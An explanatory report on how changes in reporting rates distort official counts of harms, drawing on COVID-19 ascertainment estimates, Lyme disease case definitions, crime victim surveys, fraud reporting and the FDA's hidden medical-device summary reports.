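During the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK tested large random samples of its population, whether or not people felt ill. One survey, REACT-1, tested between 95,000 and 175,000 people in England in each of 19 rounds from May 2020 to March 2022. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran another, which visited the same households repeatedly until March 2023.

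In *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months*, Eales, Haw and colleagues (2023) used REACT-1 to calculate the reporting rate, which epidemiologists call the case ascertainment rate. They assumed that an infected person tests positive for 14 days on average and that a swab detects 79% of infections. If 1% of a million people test positive, about 900 people must be catching the virus each day (10,000 ÷ 14 ÷ 0.79). The reporting rate is the number of cases officially recorded each day divided by the number of new infections each day, after an adjustment for delays.

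| Period in England | Share of infections recorded |
|---|---|
| May to early December 2020 | 28.3% |
| 30 December 2020 to 12 July 2021 | 57.6% |
| 9 September 2021 to 31 March 2022 | 33.8% |

Access to tests seems to have affected the reporting rate more than familiarity did. The rate doubled in the pandemic's second year, when everyone knew about the disease. England's rate had already risen from about 20% to 30% in summer 2020, when the government opened testing to the wider community. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* estimates that the typical US state recorded 13% of infections in spring 2020, and that the national figure was between 24% and 35% from September to the end of the year. If reporting becomes easier, a harm's reporting rate can rise even as the harm becomes much more common.

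The reporting rate fell when Omicron arrived, a variant that spread far faster than its predecessors. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* (2026), which uses the ONS survey, estimates that 35% of people in England caught the virus in the ten weeks from mid-December 2021, compared with 9% in the five months when the Alpha variant dominated. Eales and colleagues found that the reporting rate dropped sharply between December and March, and they suggest that the supply of tests could not keep up with infections. England had shortages of home tests in December and January. With the reporting rate down from 57.6% to 33.8%, a tripling of infections would raise recorded cases by a factor of only 1.8.

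These percentages are imprecise. Variants and vaccines may have changed how long people test positive, which would distort the comparison between periods. Estimates from the two surveys also differ. *The estimated disease burden of acute COVID-19 in the Netherlands in 2020* pools nine ONS-based figures for England from September to November 2020 and gets 38.7%, compared with about 30% from REACT-1. Colman, Puspitarani and colleagues (2022), in *Ascertainment rate of SARS-CoV-2 infections from healthcare and community testing*, also found that the UK rate rose and later fell, but they date the fall slightly later, to the second Omicron subvariant rather than the first.

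New Zealand had no such survey, but it measured the virus in wastewater, where infected people leave traces whether or not they take a test. *Jointly estimating epidemiological dynamics of Covid-19 from case and wastewater data* (Watson, Plank and colleagues, 2024) combines these measurements with recorded cases and estimates that the reporting rate roughly halved between April and July 2022. Recorded cases in the July wave peaked at 10,879 a day, 49% of the first wave's peak, but infections probably peaked at about 78% of their first-wave level.

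Wastewater data show changes in the reporting rate better than its level, because nobody knows exactly how much virus an infected person sheds. In the main version of the model, the estimated rate was 61% on 1 April, which would put it at about 30% in July. Other plausible assumptions about shedding give April rates from 42% to 80%.

New Zealand's case comes closest to a familiarity effect among the public. Home tests were free throughout the period and people had a legal duty to report positive results, so neither cost nor a rule change explains the drop. Watson and colleagues mention "pandemic fatigue" as a possible cause, but also note that more people were being reinfected and had milder symptoms, which gave them less reason to test. They could not separate the two explanations with their data. The estimated rate also recovered somewhat after mid-2022, which doesn't fit a steady loss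 of interest, although the estimate could also have risen because each person shed less virus.

In the United States, cases found with home tests often went unrecorded because public health agencies did not usually receive the results. *Divergence of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 and reported … case data* (Boehm, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) covers three treatment plants in northern California. From about May 2022, there were fewer recorded cases than before for a given amount of virus in the wastewater. The share of laboratory tests that were positive still had the same relationship to the amount of virus. This is what one would expect if fewer people went to a laboratory but the mix of infected and uninfected people among them stayed the same.

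### Lyme disease: fewer reports where there was most disease

Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, has grown more common in the United States over decades. Until 2022, before a state could count a case with a positive laboratory result, health department staff had to contact the patient's doctor or otherwise find out about symptoms. Kugeler, Earley and colleagues (2024), in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, write that this workload became "prohibitive" in several of the worst-affected states. These states adopted their own shortcuts, and many of their cases never reached CDC.

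Massachusetts shows how far this could distort the record. From 2017 to 2019 it contributed an average of 144 cases a year to the national count, or 2 per 100,000 people, while neighbouring New Hampshire had 109 per 100,000 and Rhode Island had 98. A reader of the national figures could have wrongly concluded that tick-borne disease was rare in Massachusetts.

In January 2022, a new case definition allowed high-incidence states to report cases on laboratory evidence alone.

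| Area | Average cases a year, 2017–2019 | Cases in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 |
| Pennsylvania | 10,369 | 8,413 |
| All high-incidence areas | 34,557 | 59,734 |
| All low-incidence areas | 2,561 | 2,817 |
| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 |

Kugeler and colleagues attribute the 69% national increase mainly to the new method rather than to a greater risk of disease. The largest increases came in states that had earlier cut back on investigations, while a few others, including Pennsylvania, reported fewer cases than before. Newer laboratory tests may also have contributed.

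Even the higher count is only about 13% of the estimated 476,000 Lyme diagnoses a year, up from about 8% for the lower count. These percentages are not true reporting rates, because some diagnoses are wrong and some recorded cases are old infections.

The count includes old infections because antibodies can persist for months or years after treatment, so a patient who is ill with something else may test positive for Lyme. This may be one reason recorded cases rose most among older people. The new definition can also miss early cases, in which a doctor recognises the typical rash before the patient has detectable antibodies. States also knew when the illness began for only 5% of cases in 2022, down from 68% in 2017–2019.

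Low-incidence states still have to investigate each Lyme case. A single infection there may show that people can catch the disease locally, which doctors and residents need to know. As with H1N1, the agencies kept requiring detailed reports where a single case was still informative. But while WHO had stopped asking heavily affected countries for individual H1N1 cases, US health officials reduced the work needed to report each Lyme case, and the recorded number rose. Nova Scotia, Canada, made the same change in January 2023, according to *Changing case definition* (Nsitem, Cram and colleagues, 2026).

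High-incidence states now count Lyme disease cases in the same way, so comparisons between them are more reliable. But because the counting method changed, Kugeler and colleagues warn against detailed comparisons with earlier years. The new data therefore cannot show how much the disease grew while the states were falling behind on counting cases.

### Did the agencies lose the trend?

For H1N1, the individual reports that WHO gave up were of limited use. *The challenges of global case reporting during pandemic A(H1N1) 2009* (Williams, Fitzner and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 18,311 detailed case records that 84 countries had sent to WHO. Only 54% included the date when symptoms began. Among the early cases with hospital data, 73% in Asia were hospitalised, compared with 33% in Europe. Many Asian countries were admitting most people who tested positive, however mild their illness, so the higher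 figure did not necessarily mean that the virus was more dangerous there. Williams and colleagues concluded that analysing such records centrally had "little value" for describing the pandemic.

WHO's replacement was cruder but better suited to tracking the trend. Countries rated how widely flu had spread, whether respiratory illness was rising or falling, how intense it was, and how much strain it put on health services. WHO's *Description of the situation* (2009) shows that in mid-July activity was falling across North America and rising in several South and Central American countries, whereas the old running totals could only go up. However, few countries rated the strain on health services, and the new system gave less detail about who was falling ill. The Associated Press reported in October 2009, in an article summarised by KFF, that ending the US count had made it harder to identify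 the groups the virus hit hardest.

The United States made a similar change for COVID-19 when its public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. The federal government stopped requiring laboratories to report negative results (*Comparative evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 laboratory testing data sources*), so CDC had to find other sources for the share of tests that were positive. CDC researchers and colleagues assessed hospital admissions as the new main indicator in *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023).

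Hospital admissions depend less than case counts on whether people test, but they track infections only while the disease stays equally severe. Eales and colleagues estimate that in England 2.6% of infections led to a hospital admission in 2020, but only 0.76% did in late 2021 and early 2022, after vaccination and the arrival of Omicron. Infections could therefore have more than tripled without any rise in admissions. The random-sample surveys made it possible to detect this change, but they were expensive, and England had ended both by spring 2023.

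## Crime: police records compared with victim surveys

England's random-sample surveys of COVID-19 lasted about three years, but governments have used the same method to measure crime for about half a century. In a victim survey, interviewers ask a random sample of people whether they were victims of certain crimes in recent months and, for each crime, whether the police found out. These answers are enough to calculate the reporting rate, without matching them to police files. If respondents describe 1,000 burglaries and say the police heard about 407 of them, the rate is 40.7%. Interviewers can also ask victims why they didn't report a crime.

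### How the surveys work

For the Crime Survey for England and Wales, an interviewer visits a randomly chosen address and picks one person aged 16 or over at random, with no substitutes. The questions cover the previous 12 months, and their wording has stayed the same since the first survey in 1982, apart from additions such as fraud. ONS's *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) reports 31,350 interviews for the year to March 2026. In the US National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), people aged 12 or over answer questions about the previous six months, and the survey covers about 240,000 people in a typical year.

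Both surveys leave out murder and crimes against businesses, including shop theft. Many people also refuse to take part. Before the pandemic, the English and Welsh survey usually had a response rate above 70%, but the latest figure is 48%. In the US survey for 2025, 53% of households took part, and 78% of the people in those households responded, giving an overall rate of about 41%. Statisticians weight the answers to match the population, but this cannot fully correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't.

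The police may not record a crime even when they hear about it. According to the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018), police in England and Wales recorded between five and six of every ten comparable crimes that victims reported from 1981 to 1999. Recording later improved, which created an apparent crime wave. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) attributes large increases in police-recorded violence since 2015 mainly to better recording. Over the past decade, the victim survey's estimate of violent incidents fell by 36%, from 1.5 million to 939,000.

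### Which crimes reach the police

*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the latest US reporting rates by offence. The frequencies below are per 1,000 people for violent crimes and per 1,000 households for property crimes.

| Offence | Frequency, 2024 | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 6.3 | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 42% | 73% |
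| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 12.0 | 43% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 79.3 | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 2.0 | 46% | 24% |
| All violent crime | 23.3 | 45% | 48% |
| All property crime | 97.6 | 30% | 31% |

The rates for robbery and rape are much less certain than they look. In 2024, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, gave half the sample a new questionnaire, and these figures come from the other half. Few respondents in any year have suffered these crimes, so a handful of answers can change the rate a lot. The crime analyst Jeff Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason the reporting rate for serious violence jumped to 60%. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, also warns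 that the small sample and low response rate make it difficult to draw conclusions about trends.

Comparing different crimes cannot separate the effect of a crime's frequency on reporting from the effects of the harm it does and what a victim gains or risks by reporting it. Other theft is by far the most common offence in the table and one of the least reported, while vehicle theft is much rarer and victims report three-quarters of it. That difference fits a familiarity effect, but the common offences are also the less serious ones, and a car owner usually needs a police report to claim on insurance. Rape and sexual assault are the rarest offences in the table, yet fewer than half of cases reached the police in either year. Following one kind of crime over time is a fairer test.

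### US reporting rose from 1973 to 2005

*Reporting crime to the police, 1973-2005* (Baumer and Lauritsen, 2010) analyses 33 years of data from the NCVS and its predecessor. It adjusts for changes in the survey's method and in the kinds of incident that people described, so that a shift towards more serious crimes would not be mistaken for a greater willingness to report. Victims became significantly more likely to report sexual assault and other assaults to the police. The increase covered male and female victims, different racial and ethnic groups, and attacks by both strangers and people the victim knew. Reporting of vehicle theft, burglary and other theft also rose.

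The increase in reporting distorted the official record. During the 1990s, the survey showed a steeper fall in crime than the FBI's statistics, which come from police records. Baumer and Lauritsen attribute about half of the difference to increased reporting. If crime falls by 40% while the reporting rate rises from 40% to 50%, for example, the number of crimes known to the police falls by only 25%.

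These results rule out a general law that people gradually stop reporting familiar crimes. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people report a harm less when it becomes common, because crime fell steeply in the 1990s. People might report a harm more when it becomes rare again, so the same effect could have raised reporting in that decade.

A period of rising crime is a better test. Between 2020 and 2024, the US rate of violent victimisation rose by 42%, from 16.4 to 23.3 per 1,000 people. Tapp and Coen write that violence reported to the police followed a similar trend. If reporting had faded as strongly as in the earlier worked example (a = 0.7), reported violence would have risen by only about 11%. The comparison begins in a pandemic year and the estimates are noisy, but they show no sign of an effect that large.

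Changes in the survey itself can also make reporting rates appear to rise or fall. An apparent decline in Dutch people's willingness to report crime between 2005 and 2015 disappears after adjusting for changes in how the interviews were done. The redesigned US questionnaire, which fully replaced the old one in 2025, also records more crime. Its estimate for 2024 is about 911,000 rapes and sexual assaults, compared with 561,000 from the old version. Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the gap between the versions is generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. If the number of sexual assaults reported to police were the same under both versions, the new questionnaire would lower the estimated reporting rate by 38% with no change in victims' behavior.

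*Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives the first year-on-year results from the new questionnaire. In the survey, serious violence fell by 25% from 2024 to 2025, whereas the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) shows violent crime falling by 9.3%. The two sources may not disagree, because the survey's published margins of error are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 5% to 41%. If the gap is real, it could mean that reporting rose again.

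### Fraud: a very common crime that few victims report

Fraud is now the most common crime in the English and Welsh survey, with an estimated 4.5 million incidents in the year to June 2026, out of a headline total of 9.7 million. It is also among the least reported. *Crime in England and Wales* counts 348,944 frauds, about 8% of the survey's estimate, that victims reported directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service. A news summary of official figures for the year to March 2025, *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, says that one in eight frauds was reported to the police or Action Fraud, which Report Fraud replaced. A Police Foundation paper on fraud policing says only that fewer than a third are reported.

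The figures for the year to March 2025 look like a familiarity effect. ONS's *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026) shows surveyed fraud rising by 31%, from 3.2 million to 4.2 million incidents. Frauds recorded by Action Fraud fell by 4%, to 299,046, so the ratio of reports to surveyed incidents dropped from 9.7% to 7.1%. In the formula from the first section, *a* would be about 1.15, high enough for reports to fall as the harm grows. A change in the broad mix of frauds doesn't explain the drop, because bank and credit account fraud, which victims might report less since banks handle it, made up almost the same share of the total in both years.

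In the next figures, for the year to June 2026, direct reports of fraud rose faster (15%) than surveyed fraud (11%). ONS attributes some of the increase in reports to improvements in the reporting system, which changed in December 2025. The ratio of reports to surveyed incidents can also change sharply in a year. For computer misuse, such as hacking, it doubled from about 4% to 8% in the year to March 2025, as surveyed incidents fell by 32% and reports to Action Fraud rose by 36%, mainly because of social media and email hacking. Sampling error affects all these comparisons. The survey and the reports also cover different periods, since people interviewed up to March 2025 could describe crimes from as early as April 2023. A one-year gap between survey and report trends is therefore poor evidence that victims have lost interest in reporting.

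Fraud is rarely reported because many victims lose little and get their money back. Of the 4.2 million incidents, about 3 million involved a loss, and 70% of those losses were under £250. Victims got all their money back in 70% of cases with a loss, and in 85% of cases of bank and credit account fraud. In 40% of all incidents, victims said they were not affected at all. But low reporting does not mean that the harm is always small. About 11% of losses were £1,000 or more. That is about 330,000 frauds, slightly more than Action Fraud recorded in total. The Police Foundation's survey of fraud victims in two police areas also found that 18% had experienced depression.

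The reasons crime victims give for not reporting fit fraud well. Tapp and Coen found that victims thought the police would not or could not do anything, considered the crime too trivial or a personal matter, or feared reprisal or getting the offender into trouble. Someone who has already had a refund, and who doubts that the police will find an anonymous fraudster abroad, has little reason to spend an hour on a form. In earlier rounds of the English and Welsh survey, the most common reason victims gave for not contacting Action Fraud was that they had never heard of it.

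Many victims of consumer fraud complain to a business, but few complain to the government. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analyses US surveys that the Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims complained to someone beyond family and friends. Thirty percent complained to the seller or manufacturer, and 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Fewer than 3% complained to any government body. Including the Better Business Bureaus, which are private organisations that handle complaints about companies, raises that figure to only 4.8%.

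Whether victims complained depended on the type of fraud. Among people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. About 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. Anderson doesn't test why, but one possible reason is that a person billed for an unwanted item knows at once that something is wrong and whom to ask for a refund, while a person whose diet pills don't work may never suspect fraud.

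The overall complaint rate barely changed across the three surveys. Mass-market fraud was not new in 2005, and after 12 more years of it, victims were not noticeably less likely to complain. However, the rate includes complaints made to anyone, and most of those never reach a public record. Comparing a period when fraud was rare with one when it was common would be a stronger test.

Other US figures are higher. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found in a 2017 survey that 42% of financial fraud victims had told a company's customer service department and 31% had told a bank or other payment provider. Police and Security News' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* puts the share who told the police at 14%. The two surveys cover different sets of frauds, which partly explains the contrast with Anderson's figures. The US has no equivalent measure for scams as a whole, including those that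 now use AI. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that there is no government-wide estimate of how many scams occur, so the FBI's count of 589,400 scam-related complaints in 2023 can't be converted into a reporting rate.

### High-crime areas and repeat victims

If the prevalence of crime itself discouraged reporting, victims in high-crime areas should report the same crime less often than victims elsewhere. Comparing raw reporting rates would not settle this, because high-crime areas may also have different kinds of crime, poorer residents and worse relations with the police.

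Baumer's earlier study, *Neighborhood Disadvantage and Police Notification by Victims of Violence* (2002), addressed part of the problem. It adjusted for features of the incident and the victim, and found that neighbourhood disadvantage made no significant difference to whether US victims reported robbery or aggravated assault. Disadvantage did matter for simple assault, the least serious of the three crimes and the one victims have most reason to hesitate to report. Victims reported it least in the most affluent and the most disadvantaged areas. Disadvantage is only a rough stand-in for the crime rate, but if living among a lot of crime steadily wore down people's willingness to report, one would expect a different pattern.

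Repeat victims offer a way to test whether personal familiarity with a crime affects reporting, however common the crime is elsewhere. In *Prior Police Contact and Subsequent Victim Reporting* (2006), Xie, Pogarsky and colleagues followed NCVS respondents and found that people were more likely to report a new crime if the police had put more effort into investigating their last one. This suggests that a victim's earlier experience can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on how the police responded.

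Victim surveys are poor at showing whether someone stops reporting after the tenth or twentieth incident. When someone has suffered a series of similar crimes, such as assaults by a partner, interviewers usually record details of only the most recent one. If the victim called the police the first three times and then stopped, the survey counts the whole series as unreported.

Surveys also limit how many crimes one person can add to the total, because a few respondents with very high numbers would make the estimates jump from year to year. The NCVS groups six or more similar crimes into a series if the victim cannot describe them separately, and counts at most ten crimes per series. The English and Welsh survey counted at most five until January 2019, when ONS introduced a higher limit for each type of crime. Under the old rule, a woman whose partner assaulted her 40 times in a year added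 five assaults to the count. The caps therefore hide some of the growth in a harm when the same people suffer it repeatedly. If those people are also less likely than others to report a crime, the caps make the overall reporting rate look too high.

### Moynihan's argument

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist and US senator, argued in his 1993 essay *Defining Deviancy Down* that a society can bear to acknowledge only so much deviant behaviour, and that when there is more, people start to treat some of it as normal. One of his examples was the St Valentine's Day Massacre of 1929, in which gangsters in Chicago murdered seven men. It shocked the country and became a legend, but by the 1990s Americans had grown used to killings on that scale.

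Moynihan drew on the sociologist Kai Erikson, who had suggested that the number of offenders a community recognises stays fairly stable, partly because police officers, courts and prison beds are limited. In the terms used here, this means a = 1, so the recorded number stays the same however much the harm grows.

The trends that Baumer and Lauritsen found are a serious problem for this argument as a general account of crime, because they show that a common harm can become less acceptable over time. Americans became less tolerant of sexual assault and of violence between people who know each other, and victims became more likely to report them. In England and Wales, ONS attributes the rise in police-recorded sexual offences partly to increased reporting by victims, along with better recording and new offences.

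However, Moynihan's example concerns public shock, and the police recorded murders in the 1990s whether or not anyone was shocked. A victim survey can't fully test his idea either, because it is an independent measure of crime only while people keep roughly the same idea of what counts as a crime. People who have come to see a shove or a threat as normal may not mention it to an interviewer, so it is missing from both the survey and police files. If tolerance then falls, respondents may start to mention minor incidents they never thought worth reporting to the police, and the measured reporting rate will drop even though nobody is reporting less.

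### Prevalence, severity and expected inaction

The crime data give little support to the idea that people stop reporting a crime simply because it is common. Low severity and the expectation that nothing will happen explain more of the differences in reporting, and reporting of even very common crimes can rise when victims' expectations change. ONS describes the reporting rate for shop theft as "very low". It thinks the recent rise in recorded cases probably reflects both more theft and better reporting, as police work more closely with retailers and encourage them to report every incident. Fraud reports from UK Finance, a banking industry body, rose 79% in the year to June 2026, mainly because it engaged more with its members.

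Recorded shop theft fell by about 10,800 (2%) in the same year, to 519,516 offences. Part of the fall may be due to reclassification. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that a theft from a shop counts as robbery if the thief uses or threatens violence against staff, and recorded robberies of business property rose by about 12,500. ONS thinks the clarification had only a small effect on the shop theft figure, but moving a few thousand cases from one category to the other would account for a good part of the fall.

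Prevalence may still reduce reporting indirectly. When a crime becomes very common, the police can investigate a smaller share of cases. Victims learn that reporting achieves nothing, and some stop doing it. Adjusting for trust in the police would remove this effect and make prevalence seem not to matter, even though the rise in crime started the process. The adjustment makes sense in a study of why victims don't report crimes, but the missing reports still affect trends in police records, whatever the cause.

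## Medical devices and consumer products: how known faults are reported

Over two decades, medical device makers in the United States reported millions of failures and injuries to the FDA, but doctors and patients could not see these reports because the agency let companies put well-known problems in a separate file.

A manufacturer normally has 30 days to send the FDA an individual report after learning that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. These reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which doctors, hospitals and researchers search for signs of device problems.

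### The alternative summary reporting programme

From 1997, the FDA let individual manufacturers apply for an exemption from this rule. Under the alternative summary reporting programme, they could list certain events in a spreadsheet and submit it periodically, usually every quarter. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped design the programme, explains its origin in Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. About 15 reviewers were receiving thousands of reports each month, and many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". A spreadsheet let them quickly look for new problems or a spike in old ones.

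The exemptions covered events that the FDA considered well-known risks of a particular device, often ones already described in the product's labelling. The agency granted 108 exemptions, according to Shuren's *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. Companies could include serious injuries in the summaries but still had to report deaths individually. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* gives one exception, for some sudden cardiac deaths among patients with certain heart valves implanted at least five years earlier.

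According to the FDA, the exemptions changed the format of a company's reports but not the threshold for reporting an event. The spreadsheets did not fit MAUDE's format, which is the reason the agency gives for not publishing them.

In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden file since 2016. They involved about 100 devices, including surgical staplers, breathing machines and balloon pumps that improve circulation. The yearly total had grown from 431,000 in 2014 to 481,000 in 2017, a year for which MAUDE's device file has about 939,000 records. Few people outside the agency knew about the programme. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, had never heard of it, and neither had the leading device experts at ECRI, a device-safety non-profit.

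The FDA ended the programme that June, revoking the exemptions of the last 13 manufacturers, and published the data. Lupkin (2019), in *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database*, put the total at 5.7 million incidents. The FDA counts over six million records, but these include follow-up reports on events already recorded. Breast implants accounted for more than 350,000 apparent injuries in summary reports, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

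### Surgical staplers in the public and hidden files

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it with staples. If it fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database for similar cases and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

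The FDA later gave figures for both files. The longer series comes from Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

| Period | Products | Public reports | Summary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Staplers | 84 | Nearly 10,000 |
| 2011–2018 | Staplers and staples | About 54,000 | More than 56,000 |

The public file held less than 1% of the reports in the first row but almost half of those in the second, probably because the second row includes reports filed under "staples". Experts told Kaiser Health News that these often involved the same problem. A surgeon who searched only for staplers would have missed many public reports as well as all the hidden ones.

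The exemption also distorted trends and made comparisons between manufacturers unreliable. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used it until July 2017. The company's public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. Staples may have failed more often, but the change in reporting is a more likely explanation for an elevenfold increase just after the exemption ended. Medtronic's main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not used the exemption, so its malfunctions went into the public file while many of Medtronic's did not.

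Even the combined total of 109,997 reports cannot be converted into a failure rate without the number of operations. ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* breaks the total down into 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions. ECRI considers the failure rate low for such a widely used device. In most of the cases it investigated, the stapler had worked as designed, and the harm came from misuse, such as clamping tissue that was too thick or too thin.

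But the figures did affect regulation. Until 2021, internal staplers were in the FDA's lowest-risk class, along with tongue depressors. In May 2019, an advisory panel that had seen the combined figures unanimously recommended a stricter class, and the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) made the change. Manufacturers must now give the agency evidence of a new stapler's safety and performance before selling it.

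It is unclear how much the publicity contributed. The FDA had received the hidden reports all along without reclassifying the devices. It withdrew the staplers' exemption in February 2019, a month before the first Kaiser Health News story but several months after the reporters began requesting records.

### Was the secrecy necessary?

The FDA's defence resembles WHO's reasons for ending the H1N1 count. Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, argued that summaries let staff review familiar events efficiently and concentrate on new or poorly understood risks.

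Manufacturers also argued that summaries prevented double counting. The FDA had created another exemption for deaths and injuries recorded in patient registries, which are databases that medical societies use to follow people with a certain implant. Abbott, which makes a heart-valve clip, pointed out that registries remove patients' identities, so the company could not tell whether it had already reported a case. It included as many as 347 deaths in a single report.

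Critics replied that doctors and the FDA use the public file for different purposes. An agency reviewer wants to find unknown hazards, while a surgeon wants to know how often a known one occurs and whether a competing product has the same problem. S. Lori Brown, a former FDA official who had studied the stapler data, warned that doctors who relied on the public reports could easily misjudge a device's safety. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said sales representatives could print out the public reports and leave out the rest.

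A third exemption covered injuries alleged in lawsuits. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports organs, could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries that went only to the FDA. One such spreadsheet listed 1,175 injuries, which appeared in the public data as a single report.

The workload argument justifies summaries, but not keeping the totals secret. In 2017, the FDA began requiring a "companion" report in MAUDE giving the number of events in each quarterly spreadsheet. These reports took little extra work, and their totals would have been enough to show a trend without details of each case. A public quarterly total is better for tracking trends than a public file containing an unknown and changing share of the reports.

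### What the successor scheme publishes

The FDA replaced the old programme with one for malfunctions only, described in its *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018). Deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports. Manufacturers of eligible devices can join without applying, and Kaiser Health News counted more than 5,600 eligible types. Most types of device are ineligible for their first two years, because the agency wants more detailed and timely information in that period.

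The scheme makes familiarity an explicit criterion. A manufacturer must file an individual report when a device malfunctions in a way it has never reported for that device. Later malfunctions of the same type can go into a quarterly summary. The rule on unexpected drug reactions is similar, but here a single earlier report is enough to make a problem "known".

The summaries appear in MAUDE, unlike the old spreadsheets. FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* explains that a company files a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and type of problem, and that each summary gives the total number of malfunctions. The public loses detail about individual cases and gets the information later, but can still see how many malfunctions there were.

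Anyone who uses the database has to add up events rather than reports. If a pump fails in the same way 400 times in one quarter and 800 times in the next, the company can file one summary each quarter, so the number of reports stays at one while the number of failures doubles. FDA's *TPLC* database, which combines information on each type of device, lists both figures for internal staplers. In 2023 there were 109 reports covering 181 events, and in 2025 there were 1,082 of each. Reports grew almost tenfold and events sixfold. Nearly all the growth came in 2024, and a jump that abrupt may reflect a change in how companies file or classify reports.

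The number of events given in a summary report can also be wrong. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in *The BMJ* that found the FDA had continued to allow other summary reports through exemptions it never made public. In 11% of the summary reports, the manufacturer incorrectly stated that the report covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. In 38%, the device problem was listed as "insufficient information", so a reader could not tell whether a known fault was becoming more common or a new one had appeared.

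Late reports, like a backlog, can also make the latest figures too low. An earlier study in the same journal, summarised in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, found that manufacturers had missed the legal deadline for over 1.2 million device reports. They submitted over 400,000 of these more than six months after learning of the event.

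### From complaint to recall

Recalls seem to be a more reliable measure of faulty products, since a single complaint isn't enough to trigger one. In the United States, a driver with a faulty car can complain to the manufacturer or to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA's staff look for patterns in the complaints and open an investigation if they suspect a safety defect. The agency can then press the manufacturer for a recall and, if it refuses, order one. Many recalls start earlier, when the manufacturer finds the defect itself.

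NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) requires manufacturers to send the agency early-warning information that could point to a defect, so it does not rely on drivers alone. Since *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting, and Motor Vehicle and Equipment Recall* (2013), makers of light vehicles have also had to specify the type of vehicle and how it is powered, which makes it easier to see whether a problem is confined to, say, hybrids.

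Medical device recalls also depend heavily on the manufacturer. The FDA rarely forces a recall, according to CEPR, a Washington think tank. Companies must tell the agency when they correct or remove a device to reduce a health risk, but not when the recall falls into the lowest-risk category, so the official list can omit those recalls.

The number of recalls measures what companies and regulators did, not how many defects exist. It can rise because a regulator hired more investigators or a large fine made manufacturers more cautious. One recall can cover a few hundred products or several million. A recall also requires a fault that someone can identify and fix. The FDA's database lists about 3,300 reports on internal staplers from 2021 to 2026, but only one recall. If most stapler injuries come from misuse, as ECRI's investigations suggest, recalling the devices would not prevent them, and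 the injuries would never appear in recall statistics.

Recalls can also change the number of reports. Under the FDA's summary scheme, a manufacturer that recalls a device over a malfunction must go back to reporting each case individually until the recall ends. If the pump that fails 400 times a quarter is recalled, its manufacturer goes from filing one report a quarter to filing 400, even though the pump fails no more often than before. The FDA uses the individual reports to see whether the recall is working. Some commenters on the proposal feared that the extra paperwork would discourage voluntary recalls. The FDA kept the rule but applied it only to recalls that companies have to report.

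### Recall fatigue

Safety officials worry that people pay less attention to recalls as the notices become more common, a problem they call recall fatigue. Many people don't act on recalls. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household goods, told a workshop in 2017 that the overall correction rate for recalled products was about 65%, including goods still in shops and warehouses, but about 6% for products already in consumers' hands. Car owners respond much more often, but roughly a quarter to a third of recalled cars in the United States go unrepaired.

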